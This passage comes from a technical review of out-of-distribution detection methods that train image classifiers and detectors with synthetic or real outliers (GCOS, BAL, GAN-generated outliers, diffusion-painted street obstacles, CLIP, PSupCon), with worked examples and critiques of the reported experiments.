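The printed algorithm doesn't quite match this reasoning. It scales every mixture to length 1 before computing the losses, which removes the shrinkage in the formula. If the overall mean has length 5, for example, a vector of length 1 is always between 4 and 6 units from it, whatever the network learns. The algorithm also draws s at random. The expected loss for a mixture at distance r is then (r − ρ̄)² plus a constant, where ρ̄ is the average target, so several targets have the same effect as one. The extra network also can't predict a random number better than chance. But in the experiments, using four targets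 instead of one lowered FPR95 by about five points on CIFAR-100, so the code may differ from the printed version.

On near-OOD images, the method had an AUROC of 92.4% with CIFAR-10 as ID, compared with 90.7% for the nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary classifier. Its AUROC was 83.1% with CIFAR-100 as ID, compared with 81.6% for the maximum logit, and 84.2% with ImageNet-200, compared with 82.4% for LogitNorm. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 77.2% to 78.9%.

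These results use the score that worked best on each dataset, which was feature length on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the class probabilities on CIFAR-100 and MSP on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100, feature length had an AUROC of only 43.1%, worse than guessing, although training is meant to make ID and OOD features differ in length. This is hard to reconcile with a plot in the same paper, where ID features are clearly longer than OOD features on CIFAR-100. *BootOOD* states that the score was chosen using only ID validation images, but it isn't possible to tell from those images which score detects unknown inputs best.

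Complete collapse would also leave the pseudo-features with little variety. Ten class means form 45 pairs, so all the mixtures would lie on 45 line segments in a 512-dimensional space.

### Moving off the main subspace

GCOS, the method of Karzanov and Detyniecki from the previous section, moves from a class mean along a low-variance direction, or the average of several, to a point whose Mahalanobis distance lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out ID features. The sign of the direction is random. The class mean and direction come from recent training features, whose mean and covariance differ slightly from those of the held-out features used to set the distance, so GCOS finds the step size by binary search.

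Small datasets make the percentiles unreliable. One experiment uses 1,394 training photographs of ten dog breeds, or about 139 per breed. If GCOS holds out a tenth of them, as it appears to do on a larger dataset, each breed has about 14 held-out images, and the 95th and 99th percentiles both fall between the breed's two highest scores.

The loss compares the energy E of an ID feature z with that of a pseudo-feature v:

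L = max(0, E(z) − E(v) + m)

The margin m is the gap between the median and the 95th percentile of the ID scores in the batch. (Karzanov and Detyniecki print the score without the minus sign that belongs to the energy, which would train the detector in the wrong direction.)

Choosing the sign at random creates a problem for this loss. Suppose the dog class mean has an energy of −10, and a step forwards raises the energy by 3. If the dog logit is far above the others, a step backwards lowers the energy by about 3, so one pseudo-feature looks less familiar than the mean and the other looks more familiar. When the last layer is linear, the energy score is a convex function of the feature, so no choice of last-layer weights can make both pseudo-features less familiar than the mean. For a dog at the class mean, the two losses add up to at least 2m. Any benefit must come mainly from changes in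 the earlier layers.

The main experiments use four datasets, only two of which contain unfamiliar classes. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| ID data | OOD images | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Known digits in new colours | 94.71 | 99.50 | 92.90 |
| Dog breeds | Other breeds | 99.25 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
| Industrial products | Defects in the same products | 80.37 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
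| Diabetic eye disease | Other eye diseases | 70.52 | 79.23 | 76.60 |

GCOS outperforms VOS on all four datasets in the main results, but on digits and dogs its mean over five runs is lower than the VOS result. Karzanov and Detyniecki don't report repeated runs of VOS on these datasets, so the comparison isn't exact. The GCOS lead on industrial products and eye diseases is more convincing because it is large.

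A test on CIFAR-10 kept the loss from VOS and changed only the outliers. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, Gaussian outliers gave an AUROC of 87.1% and GCOS outliers 83.6%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the results were 76.5% and 76.1%. Low-variance directions therefore don't seem to be better in general, even for near-OOD images.

The binary search also becomes slow with many classes. It takes 36 milliseconds per batch with ten classes, but 3.8 seconds with 1,000.

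### Training a generator of features

Instead of choosing a direction in advance, Pei, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (2022), train one small network to generate features and another to recognise genuine ones. The second network, the discriminator, outputs D(f; c), its estimate of the probability that f is a genuine feature of class c. The classifier itself stays fixed. Their method, BAL, trains the discriminator on four kinds of negative example:

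1. **Uniform features.** For each entry of the feature, BAL finds the smallest and largest values in the batch and draws a number between them. It gives the result a random class.
2. **Generated features.** The generator turns random noise and a class label into a feature that should resemble the training features of that class.
3. **Moved features.** BAL moves a generated feature f to where the discriminator's output is lower: f̃ = f − ε · sgn(∂D/∂f).
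4. **Mismatched labels.** BAL pairs a real feature with the wrong class, such as the feature of a dog with the label "cat".

If the feature is (2, 1), the gradient is (0.3, −0.1) and ε is 0.1, the moved feature is (1.9, 1.1). Each entry moves by the same amount, and only the direction depends on the gradient. BAL draws ε from a normal distribution. If its mean is zero, half of the moves go the wrong way, towards features that the discriminator scores as more genuine.

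The uniform features are meant to be easy for the discriminator to tell from training features. For example, if each of a training feature's 512 entries ranges from 0 to 2 within a batch, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.4, a typical training feature has length 12.8 and a typical uniform feature has length 26.1. The discriminator can separate the two by length without learning anything about the shape of the classes. The moved features are supposed to provide the harder examples, and they improve as the generator does.

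The loss for uniform features v with random labels c′ and real features z with correct labels c is

L = λ_c · E[log D(v; c′)] − E[log D(z; c)]

Ignoring the labels, with λ_c = 0.7, this loss is lowest when D is 1 wherever the density of real features is more than 0.7 times the uniform density, and 0 everywhere else. Pei and colleagues set λ_c below 1 because a uniform feature might fall inside a real class and receive that class's label. This should almost never happen in hundreds of dimensions.

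To score a test image, BAL multiplies the classifier's confidence by the discriminator's output for the predicted class:

S(x) = max_k p_k · D(z; ĉ)

The dog and the wolf from the first section both had a confidence of 99.3%. An output of 0.9 for the dog would give a score of 0.89, and an output of 0.3 for the wolf would give a score of 0.30.

With CIFAR-10 as ID and TinyImageNet as OOD, FPR95 fell from 41.1% for MSP to 17.9% with only an ordinary generator and discriminator. Adding mismatched labels lowered it to 9.3%, and then adding the uniform loss lowered it to 5.0%. AUROC changed much less over these last two steps, from 96.6% to 97.0%. The uniform loss also includes the moved features, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute. Pei and colleagues compared several values of λ_c on the same two datasets, which probably makes the result somewhat optimistic.

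One argument for uniform sampling is that it avoids the false assumption that features are Gaussian. With two-dimensional features, uniform sampling reached 96.5% AUROC and Gaussian sampling reached 94.3%, but with 512 dimensions both reached 98.1%.

Keeping the classifier fixed preserves its accuracy, but BAL can't detect a wolf as out-of-distribution if the classifier gives it the same feature as a dog. More surprisingly, in a test with a classifier of dogs and cats, the detector accepted a picture of macarons as a dog.

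### Which unknown inputs each method leaves out

A feature with three entries is enough to compare the directions. The first entry separates the classes, with a mean of 3 for dogs and −3 for cats and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The second records body size, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The third records leg length, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1.

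The example also includes three unknown animals. A fox at (0, 0, 0) is halfway between dogs and cats. A wolf at (3, 0, 0.6) differs from the average dog only in its longer legs, and a bear at (3, 5, 0) only in its size. The table shows whether each method places pseudo-features near each animal or in its direction.

| Method | Fox | Wolf | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing with the nearest feature | Yes | No | No |
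| BootOOD | Yes | No | No |
| GCOS | No | Yes | No |
| BAL, uniform features | Yes | No | No |

Mixing a dog with a cat leaves leg length close to 0, so neither mixing method produces anything like the wolf. BootOOD's distance rule could make the wolf and the bear harder to detect, because both are farther from the centre than the average dog. But BootOOD mixes distant classes, so it could cover a toy dog on wheels, which lies somewhere between dogs and trucks. Mixing with the nearest feature would probably miss it.

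GCOS sets aside the first two entries because they account for nearly all the variance within a class. If the features are Gaussian, it places pseudo-features at leg lengths between 0.28 and 0.34 in either direction, so they cover the wolf's direction but not the fox's or the bear's. BAL's uniform features stay within the range of the batch, which would extend to about 3 for body size and 0.3 for leg length. Its moved features can leave that range, but only by a small step.

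A Mahalanobis detector working in three dimensions would flag all three animals without any pseudo-features, because each is at least five standard deviations from the nearest class. In 512 dimensions, it would accept all three, as it did the wolf in the previous section. Pseudo-features can help there by focusing training on a few directions, if the unknown inputs differ from the known classes in those directions.

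## Image generators and pretrained models as sources of outside data

The pseudo-features in the last two sections came from the training data, so they covered only the directions that someone had thought to sample. An image generator trained on pictures from the web can produce images of wolves, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. A researcher can train a classifier on such images without collecting any outliers, but the method still relies on outside data that the generator's developers collected.

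"Without real outliers" can mean that the system has learned only from in-distribution images, or just that nobody collected outliers for this classifier. In the second case, a good result may come more from the outside data than from the detection method.

### A generator that learns only from ID images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator G, which turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator ordinarily learns to imitate the training images. In their paper on confidence-calibrated classifiers, Lee and colleagues instead wanted images from the edge of the training data. They train the generator, the discriminator and the classifier together on a loss with three parts:

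L = −log p_y(x) + β · KL(U ‖ p(G(z))) + [log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second is the OE loss, up to a constant, with generated images as the outliers. The third is the usual GAN loss. The classifier minimises the first two parts, the discriminator maximises the third, and the generator minimises the second and third. This trains the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real but for which the classifier assigns similar probabilities to all classes.

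A toy experiment with points in a plane shows the benefit of placing outliers near the edge of the training data. With 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident on points close to the training data, but with the same number in a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the training data.

The second part of the loss has an awkward consequence. Take β = 1 and three images that the generator might produce:

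| Generated image | Classifier's output | KL term | D | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 99.3% dog | 6.20 | 0.4 | 5.69 |
| Indistinct animal | 10% for each class | 0 | 0.2 | −0.22 |
| Random noise | 10% for each class | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |

The generator prefers the indistinct animal to the noise, as intended. But it avoids the wolf, the one image that would correct a mistake by the classifier. Lee and colleagues justify the KL term by treating exp(KL) as an approximation of the ID density, which would make the wolf about 490 times as typical as the indistinct animal. This approximation fails exactly where a classifier is confidently wrong. (They also state that training must converge because every update lowers the loss, but the discriminator's updates raise it.)

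The method still improved detection. These are FPR95s on LSUN scenes for the same type of network, including results with real outliers from one other dataset for comparison.

| ID data | Ordinary classifier | Real outliers | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 89.5% (house numbers) | 60.9% |
| House numbers | 53.7% | 0.0% (CIFAR-10) | 1.1% |

Training on the generator's images worked much better than training on badly chosen real outliers and almost as well as training on good ones. Images from an ordinary GAN, which imitates the training images, often helped too, but less. However, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose the batch size, learning rate and β, so only the training was free of real outliers. The approach also may not work on larger photographs. In the VOS experiments on object detection, training on GAN images did no better than training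 without outliers.

### Backgrounds of the training images

Photographs of birds also contain branches and sky, which may resemble the scenery in OOD images. *FodFoM* and other methods treat background regions of the training images as pseudo-outliers. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a version that works with features and uses no outside data:

1. Take a trained classifier and keep the grid of local feature vectors that it computes for an image, before it averages them into a single feature.
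2. Apply the last layer to each local vector, and count the vector as background if the correct class gets a probability below δ.
3. Fine-tune the network with the classification loss and a penalty of max(0, ‖z‖ − μ) for each background vector z, which shortens it to length μ or less.

δ is 0.1 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred, exactly the probability that a random guess is correct. A patch of grass that leaves the classifier completely undecided therefore doesn't count as background, but a dog's ear counts as background if it looks more like a cat's.

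Suppose the grid has 16 vectors and μ is 1. If an OOD image shows only scenery and training has shortened all 16 vectors to at most 1, their average is also at most 1 long. If a photograph of a dog has six identical foreground vectors of length 10, its average is at least 3.1 long, even if the other ten vectors, each at most 1 long, point the opposite way. The scenery image's shorter average feature lowers its logits and therefore its energy score. But a wolf whose six foreground vectors match the dog's gets an equally long feature.

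The table gives average FPR95s. TagFog is a competing method that trains on an additional set of fake OOD images.

| ID data | Energy, ordinary classifier | Energy, background training | NPOS | TagFog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 35.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 59.9% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 33.5% |

Clipping unusually large activations before computing the energy lowered the ImageNet-100 result slightly further, to 31.8%. With clipping, the method had the lowest FPR95 of the methods compared on both scene collections, but it accepted 30.0% of textures, while SSD+ accepted 8.0%. These results would be expected if the method mainly teaches the network to ignore scenery. The paper attributes the method's success to OOD images that are semantically similar to the ID classes, but its tests on CIFAR used house numbers, textures and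 scenes, not animals similar to those in the ID classes.

### Outliers drawn by web-trained generators

Stable Diffusion is an image generator trained on web images and their captions. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes how Dream-OOD (2023) uses such a generator. Dream-OOD trains image features to match the text embeddings of the class names, samples embeddings outside the training classes, and uses the generator to decode them into images. Du also considers simpler ways to make the embeddings, such as interpolating between two classes or adding noise. FodFoM (2024) also uses a generator to make images that are close in meaning to the training classes.

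Unlike a pseudo-feature, a generated outlier image can be checked by eye, and its loss trains every layer of the network. But the method depends on outside knowledge of what objects look like and what people call them.

A recent study of street scenes shows how much outside knowledge can enter in this way. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, train an object detector to find known objects and label anything else as an extra class. They make the outliers as follows:

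1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene, which gave 90 classes of animals, household items and other objects.
2. Have Stable Diffusion paint one of these objects over a known object or onto an empty stretch of road.
3. Check the result with Grounding DINO, a pretrained detector that finds objects named in a text prompt. It supplies a tighter box around the new object.
4. If Grounding DINO finds the original kind of object instead, restore the original image. If it finds nothing, delete the box.

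The method uses ChatGPT to suggest what would be unusual, Stable Diffusion to generate images of it and Grounding DINO to locate it in those images. The detectors also start from weights trained on other large image collections. Ilyas and colleagues describe the method as requiring no real OOD data, which is true only in the looser sense that it needs no collected set of real outliers.

Generated outliers, like real ones, need to be checked for objects from the known classes. In 1,307 cases, Stable Diffusion had replaced a car with another car. Restoring these images raised the detector's average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Average precision rises when a detector finds more objects, draws tighter boxes and makes fewer false detections.

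On RoadObstacle, a test set of real obstacles on roads, the new detector found 474 of 557 unknown objects, with 471 false detections. A detector trained with VOS found 16, and one trained only on known objects found 142. This comparison favours drawn outliers because an object painted into a scene trains the network both to propose a box and to score it, while VOS only trains it to score boxes it has already proposed. This advantage has little to do with how realistic the drawn objects are.

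A quarter of the drawn outliers gave most of the benefit. Average precision on RoadObstacle was 12.0% without outliers, 46.4% with a quarter of them and 48.7% with all of them. Average precision on the known objects fell by 1.7 points with the full set and by 0.4 points with a quarter.

### Pretrained features and zero-shot detection

A pretrained network can also serve as the detector's feature extractor. In *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) used a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet without labels and never retrained it on the ID data. They grouped the ID features into clusters and scored each test image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. The AUROCs below are in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

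| OOD data | ImageNet features, with labels | ImageNet features, without labels | CSI, trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 86.3 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| Scenes, corrected | 69.9 | 92.9 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 76.8 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.4 | 81.7 | 89.2 |

The features learned without labels did better than those learned with labels on all four OOD datasets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a classifier keeps mainly the information relevant to its own labels, which may not help with other data. But even the better pretrained features scored 7.5 points below CSI on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, so a general feature extractor may not preserve the fine distinctions a particular task needs.

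CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions, so it can compare an image with a sentence. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, use this for detection without any training images. If dogs are the only known class, they compare the test image with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of something". With s_1 and s_2 for the two cosine similarities, the ID score is

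S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · (s_1 − s_2)))

A dog image with similarities of 0.27 and 0.22 scores 99.3%, while a wolf image with 0.23 and 0.22 scores 73%. CLIP's features may separate wolves from dogs without the user having to name wolves, because images of the two animals had different captions in pretraining.

The next table gives average AUROCs (%) for tests in which one class is ID and the others are OOD. The first column gives results for a two-class discriminator trained from scratch to separate the ID class from real outliers.

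| Dataset | Discriminator with real outliers | CLIP, no training | CLIP, fine-tuned with real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 97.7 | 99.88 | 99.90 |
| Bird species | 84.1 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Textures | 73.3 | 90.2 | 94.6 |
| Clothing | 86.4 | 89.0 | 94.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4 | 59.0 | 96.0 |

Without further training, CLIP did better than the discriminator did with real outliers on every dataset except the digits, where CLIP was only slightly better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped most on the datasets where CLIP was weakest. Fine-tuning used ID images as well as outliers, so the table doesn't show how much the outliers contributed.

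The shared benchmark OpenOOD v1.5 also includes CLIP and DINOv2, another large pretrained image model. Zhang and colleagues usually train a classifier on ID images, but they treat these two models as exceptions because both had already learned from large amounts of other data. Results with these models therefore don't measure the same thing as results for CIDER or VOS trained from scratch.

### When a few real outliers are enough

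Liznerski and colleagues also asked how many real outliers a network without pretraining needs. With a single ImageNet class as ID, about 256 random images from other classes were enough for their discriminator to beat the 91.6% AUROC of CSI, which trains without real outliers. If 256 suitable images are available, a complex method that avoids using real outliers may not be worthwhile.

With even fewer outliers, the shape of the accepted region matters. An ordinary discriminator accepts everything on one side of a boundary in feature space. Liznerski and colleagues compared it with hypersphere classification, which gives an input with feature φ(x) an ID probability of exp(−‖φ(x)‖²) and so accepts only a ball around the origin. Its loss is

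- for an ID image: ‖φ(x)‖²
- for an outlier: −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²))

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, while one at 4 has a loss of 0.02. Even without outliers, the first term draws the ID images together. This method did better than the discriminator when there were fewer than about eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and fewer than about 32 on ImageNet and bird species.

Liznerski and colleagues raised the average AUROC on ten ImageNet classes to 79.3% with a single outlier, but they found that image by searching for the one with the best test result, which nobody could do in practice. The worst choices pushed AUROC below 50%, and the most harmful images often had colours similar to those of the ID class. This may be consistent with Lee and colleagues' case for outliers close to the ID data, because 100 nearby points can surround a class, whereas one image can only push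 the boundary from one side.

Random photographs also have limits as outliers. The networks needed more of them when the ID data included several classes. On a dataset of manufacturing defects, adding more ImageNet images barely helped, since photographs of unrelated objects give a network little information about how a damaged screw differs from a good one. Hypersphere classification reached about 70% AUROC on this dataset and the discriminator 66%, compared with about 99% for the best specialised methods.

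### Do pseudo-outliers still help a pretrained model?

Grounding DINO can already find many unusual objects from a text prompt. Ilyas and colleagues recently fine-tuned it on street scenes with drawn outliers and compared the fine-tuned model's average precision with the original's.

| Test set | Grounding DINO, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with drawn outliers |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 48.3% | 54.3% |
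| RoadAnomaly | 19.5% | 29.3% |
| LostAndFound | 26.4% | 29.2% |

Better prompts raised the original model's RoadAnomaly result to 22.7%, which leaves a gain of 6.6 points from fine-tuning. The drawn outliers seem to help even a detector pretrained on broad outside data. However, fine-tuning also adapted the model to street scenes, which could explain some of the gain. Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned a version on the known objects alone, but they report only its score on those objects, so their results don't separate the two effects.

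The name of the extra class also affected performance. Grounding DINO represents classes by their names, and its text encoder splits "OOD" into two fragments with little meaning. In a separate comparison, renaming the class "anomaly" raised average precision from 21.4% to 26.9% on RoadAnomaly but lowered it from 27.4% to 25.7% on LostAndFound.

In the earlier NPOS experiments with CLIP on image classification, pseudo-outliers helped substantially only when training also drew each class into a compact cluster.

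### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned web images, which must include wolves and probably most of the other classes that researchers treat as unknown. Liznerski and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models may be spurious for this reason and may not generalise to other data. In CLIP's defence, they cite a check in which its developers removed the data that overlapped with their test tasks and found only an insignificant average drop in performance. This makes it unlikely that CLIP relies on having memorised the test images. The check is less reassuring about prior exposure to the classes, because removing every copy of one wolf photograph leaves the other wolf photographs in the training data.

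CLIP's pretraining collection is more than 300 times as large as the ImageNet training set, and nobody selected it to avoid the classes in the OOD test images. Avoiding those classes is hard even in much smaller collections. Zhang and colleagues require training outliers to come from different classes than the OOD test images. They provide no training outliers for the full 1,000-class ImageNet, partly because they had difficulty finding images that don't overlap with the test sets.

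A model won't necessarily detect a class just because it saw that class in pretraining. The network used by Xiao and colleagues was pretrained on ImageNet, yet it separated ImageNet images from CIFAR-10 slightly less well than CSI, which had never trained on them. But that network learned without labels. CLIP learns from captions that distinguish wolves from dogs, so seeing a class in pretraining may help it much more.

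Whether this makes a test unfair depends on what the detector will encounter in use. A driving system's own training data may not include sofas on motorways, but web images do include sofas, so a model pretrained on them can help detect a sofa on the road just as it did in the test. A new kind of manufacturing defect may be absent from the pretraining data, in which case a high score on sofas is poor evidence that the detector will catch the defect.

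To test whether their method depends on generating the same classes that appear in the test sets, Ilyas and colleagues removed those classes, 20 of their 90 outlier classes, and trained again. For a vision-only detector, average precision on LostAndFound fell from 32.0% to 30.5%, compared with 31.5% after removing 20 classes that weren't in the test sets. For Grounding DINO, it fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the shared classes and to 25.1% without the other 20. Generating the exact test classes therefore explains little of the method's success. But the experiment removed the classes only from the generated outliers, not from the data used to pretrain Stable Diffusion and Grounding DINO. A stricter test would withhold the classes from pretraining as well, or use objects that didn't exist when the pretraining data were collected.

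## Real against synthetic outliers in the same detector

Comparisons of real and synthetic outliers often also vary the network, the loss or the length of training, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in performance to the outliers. It is better to train the same detector several times and change only the source of outliers. Seifi and colleagues came close to this with PSupCon, their prototype method.

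### Textures and mixed features in PSupCon

Both versions of the detector were a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained for 500 passes through the ID data and then fine-tuned for 50 more. One used real outliers from a collection of texture photographs, and the other used pseudo-features, made by mixing each training feature with the nearest one from another class. Both used the maximum logit as the score. These are the average FPR95s over ten OOD datasets.

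| ID data | Ordinary classifier | PSupCon, no outliers | PSupCon, pseudo-features | PSupCon, real textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.02% | 14.49% | 13.52% | 12.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.67% | 55.43% | 51.29% | 50.97% |

Longer training doesn't explain the improvement from outliers, because fine-tuning without them gave 14.46% on CIFAR-10.

The real textures appear to do better by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, but the version trained on them has an unfair advantage because one of the ten OOD datasets is the same texture collection. The next table therefore gives the average over the other nine datasets.

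| ID data | Outliers | Sum of ten FPR95s | Textures | Mean of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 144.97 | 14.09 | 14.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pseudo-features | 134.88 | 16.57 | 13.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Real textures | 120.44 | 4.95 | 12.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 554.35 | 66.14 | 54.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pseudo-features | 512.97 | 54.23 | 50.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Real textures | 509.71 | 51.22 | 50.94% |

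The lead of the real textures shrinks to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 points on CIFAR-100. Seifi and colleagues report no standard deviations, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. (With CIFAR-10 as ID, their main table and supplement swap the two versions' results on CIFAR-100, 36.04% and 36.42%, but this changes the averages by only 0.04 points.)

### How much comes from the features?

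With CIFAR-10 as ID, the ordinary classifier had an average FPR95 of 22.80% on the same nine datasets. PSupCon without outliers lowered this by 8.3 points. Adding real textures lowered it by another 1.7 points, and adding pseudo-features instead lowered it by 1.4. Better features therefore account for 83% of the total improvement with real textures. With CIFAR-100 as ID, PSupCon without outliers lowered the average by 15.0 points and adding either kind of outlier lowered it by another 3.3, so better features account for 82% of the improvement.

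This split depends on the order of the two changes. Seifi and colleagues also fine-tuned the ordinary classifier on the textures, using Liu and colleagues' energy loss. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average over the nine datasets from 22.80% to 17.61%. In this order, the outliers contribute 5.2 points, and switching to PSupCon and its outlier loss contributes the remaining 4.8. The two improvements evidently overlap, so the outliers seem to contribute less when they are added last.

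The split also changes with the network. The supplement reports the same experiment with ResNet-50, a larger network, again with averages that exclude the texture dataset.

| ID data | Ordinary classifier | PSupCon, no outliers | PSupCon, pseudo-features | PSupCon, real textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 70.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% |

With CIFAR-100 as ID, PSupCon's features were hardly better than the ordinary classifier's, so nearly all of the improvement came from the outliers. Real textures also beat pseudo-features by 8.9 points.

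I am cautious about this result because the network without outliers accepted 99.8% of handwritten digits and ranked them as more familiar than ID images over half the time. Fine-tuning may have repaired an unusually poor network. Real textures lowered the FPR95 on digits to 8.6%, while pseudo-features lowered it only to 50.1%. Digits and house numbers account for 87% of the textures' lead. Seifi and colleagues also fine-tuned this network for 25 passes with textures but only 10 with pseudo-features.

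### Where the two kinds of outlier differ

ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as ID shows a similar pattern on individual datasets. The version with real textures accepted 2.8% of handwritten digits and 0.9% of house numbers, compared with 8.1% and 5.4% for the version with pseudo-features. On the near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, both versions had an FPR95 of about 36%, down from 41% without outliers. They were also almost equal on TinyImageNet, at about 26%.

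Surprisingly, textures help as much as mixed features on images of unfamiliar objects. Learning to reject patterns such as fur or scales on their own may make the network rely more on shape, but the experiment doesn't test this. Pseudo-features were clearly better on only one dataset, the scenes of Places365, where their FPR95 was 14.5%, compared with 21.2% for textures.

Places365 accounts for the whole average benefit of mixing and is also the main reason the CIFAR-10 result is close. Without Places365 and the textures, the average over the remaining eight datasets is 12.98% with pseudo-features and 11.79% with real textures.

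The choice of score matters too. The supplement also reports results with energy and MSP, which give these averages over the nine datasets:

| Score | Pseudo-features | Real textures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Energy | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| MSP | 16.5% | 14.8% |

Real textures lead by about 1.7 points with either of the other scores. Correcting for textures in the test therefore removes most of their advantage only with the maximum logit.

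### Differences in the loss

The two versions don't use exactly the same loss. Both push the outliers' vectors away from ID vectors after the projection head, but this term has a weight of 1 for real outliers and 0.5 for pseudo-features. The version with real outliers also has a second term, which acts on features before the head:

L = (1/M) · Σ_i (1/K) · log Σ_k exp(f′_i·θ_k/τ)

Here f′_i is the feature of the i-th of M outliers and θ_k is the prototype of class k. The term is large when an outlier lies close to any prototype, so it pushes a texture away from the class it most resembles.

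Without this second term, the average FPR95 with real textures on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.01% to 12.45% over all ten datasets. This 0.44-point increase is larger than the 0.3-point lead that remained without the texture dataset. A comparison with matched losses might therefore show no lead for real textures with the maximum logit, but Seifi and colleagues give only the average for the reduced loss, so the texture result can't be removed from it.

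An unsuitable loss can do far more harm than the choice between these outliers. Fine-tuning PSupCon on the same textures with the energy loss reduced FPR95 on textures from 14.1% to 2.7%, but raised the average over the other nine datasets from 14.5% to 27.4%. FPR95 rose from 1.6% to 45.8% on digits and from 3.7% to 65.0% on cropped scenes.

One possible reason is that PSupCon's features and prototypes have length 1, so each logit lies between −1 and 1. If ten prototypes are spread as far apart as possible, a feature exactly at the dog prototype has a logit of 1 for dog and −0.11 for each other class, which gives an energy score of 2.38 at a temperature of 1. A feature at right angles to all ten prototypes has ten logits of 0 and a score of 2.30. Energy hardly separates an image that matches the dog prototype perfectly from one that resembles none of the classes, so training may have to distort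 the features to create a larger gap.

### A second real collection, and both kinds together

The supplement also tests TinyImageNet as the source of real outliers, and a combination of textures and pseudo-features. These networks were trained for 100 passes with CIFAR-10 as ID. The average below covers only house numbers, Places365, CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits, because the other two test sets supplied the outliers.

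| Outliers | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Pseudo-features | 20.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 19.4% |
| Textures | 18.9% |
| Textures and pseudo-features | 17.8% |

Combining textures and pseudo-features worked best. It lowered FPR95 by 3.4 points, about the sum of the improvements from textures alone (2.3) and pseudo-features alone (1.0). This suggests that the two help with partly different inputs. However, the combined version applied the full loss to both kinds of outlier, including a term that the pseudo-feature-only version omits, so some of the improvement may come from the different loss.

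TinyImageNet outliers helped less with near-OOD images than textures did, even though TinyImageNet resembles CIFAR-10 more closely. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 47.6% without outliers, 47.2% with TinyImageNet, 46.4% with pseudo-features and 43.7% with textures. TinyImageNet helped most on handwritten digits, where it lowered FPR95 from 5.3% to 1.9%.

Seifi and colleagues suggest that textures work better because they don't represent specific objects. Another possible reason is that TinyImageNet contains several breeds of dog and cat. If these images stayed in the outlier set, training pushed ordinary dogs and cats away from their own classes.

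*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* mentions several methods that synthesise more informative outliers from a collection of real ones, aiming to bring the training outliers closer to those met in use. This could help when the collection covers the wrong region, but these methods still need a collection to start from.

### VOS and outlier exposure in object detection

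Du and colleagues compared VOS, which samples pseudo-features from Gaussian tails, with OE in an object detector. Both versions used a ResNet-50, with the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC as ID data. The real outliers for OE came from OpenImages, a large collection of labelled photographs. With COCO objects as OOD data, the AUROC was 88.70% for VOS and 90.18% for OE.

The ordinary object detector's energy score had an AUROC of 83.69%. VOS raised this by 5.0 points without any outside images, while OE raised it by 6.5 points. The 1.5-point difference is close to the standard deviation of 1.2 points across three VOS runs. Du and colleagues give no standard deviation for OE and no FPR95 for this comparison.

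This experiment is less closely matched than the one with PSupCon because OE and VOS use quite different losses as well as different outliers. A difference in AUROC could come from either.

OE may also benefit from overlap between the training and test classes. Du and colleagues removed images of the PASCAL VOC classes from the training outliers, but they don't mention removing images of the unfamiliar COCO classes. OpenImages and COCO both include elephants and pizzas, for example. If such images stayed in the training set, OE was trained on some of the same kinds of objects that appear in the test.

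Training on real outliers can also make detection worse. In the earlier comparison of outlier sources for VOS, using real background regions gave an AUROC of 77.3%, lower than using no outliers at all. Du and colleagues attribute this to the background regions being too similar to ID data. A proposed background region can include part of a known object, such as a dog's leg, and training on it as an outlier would teach the detector to reject dogs.

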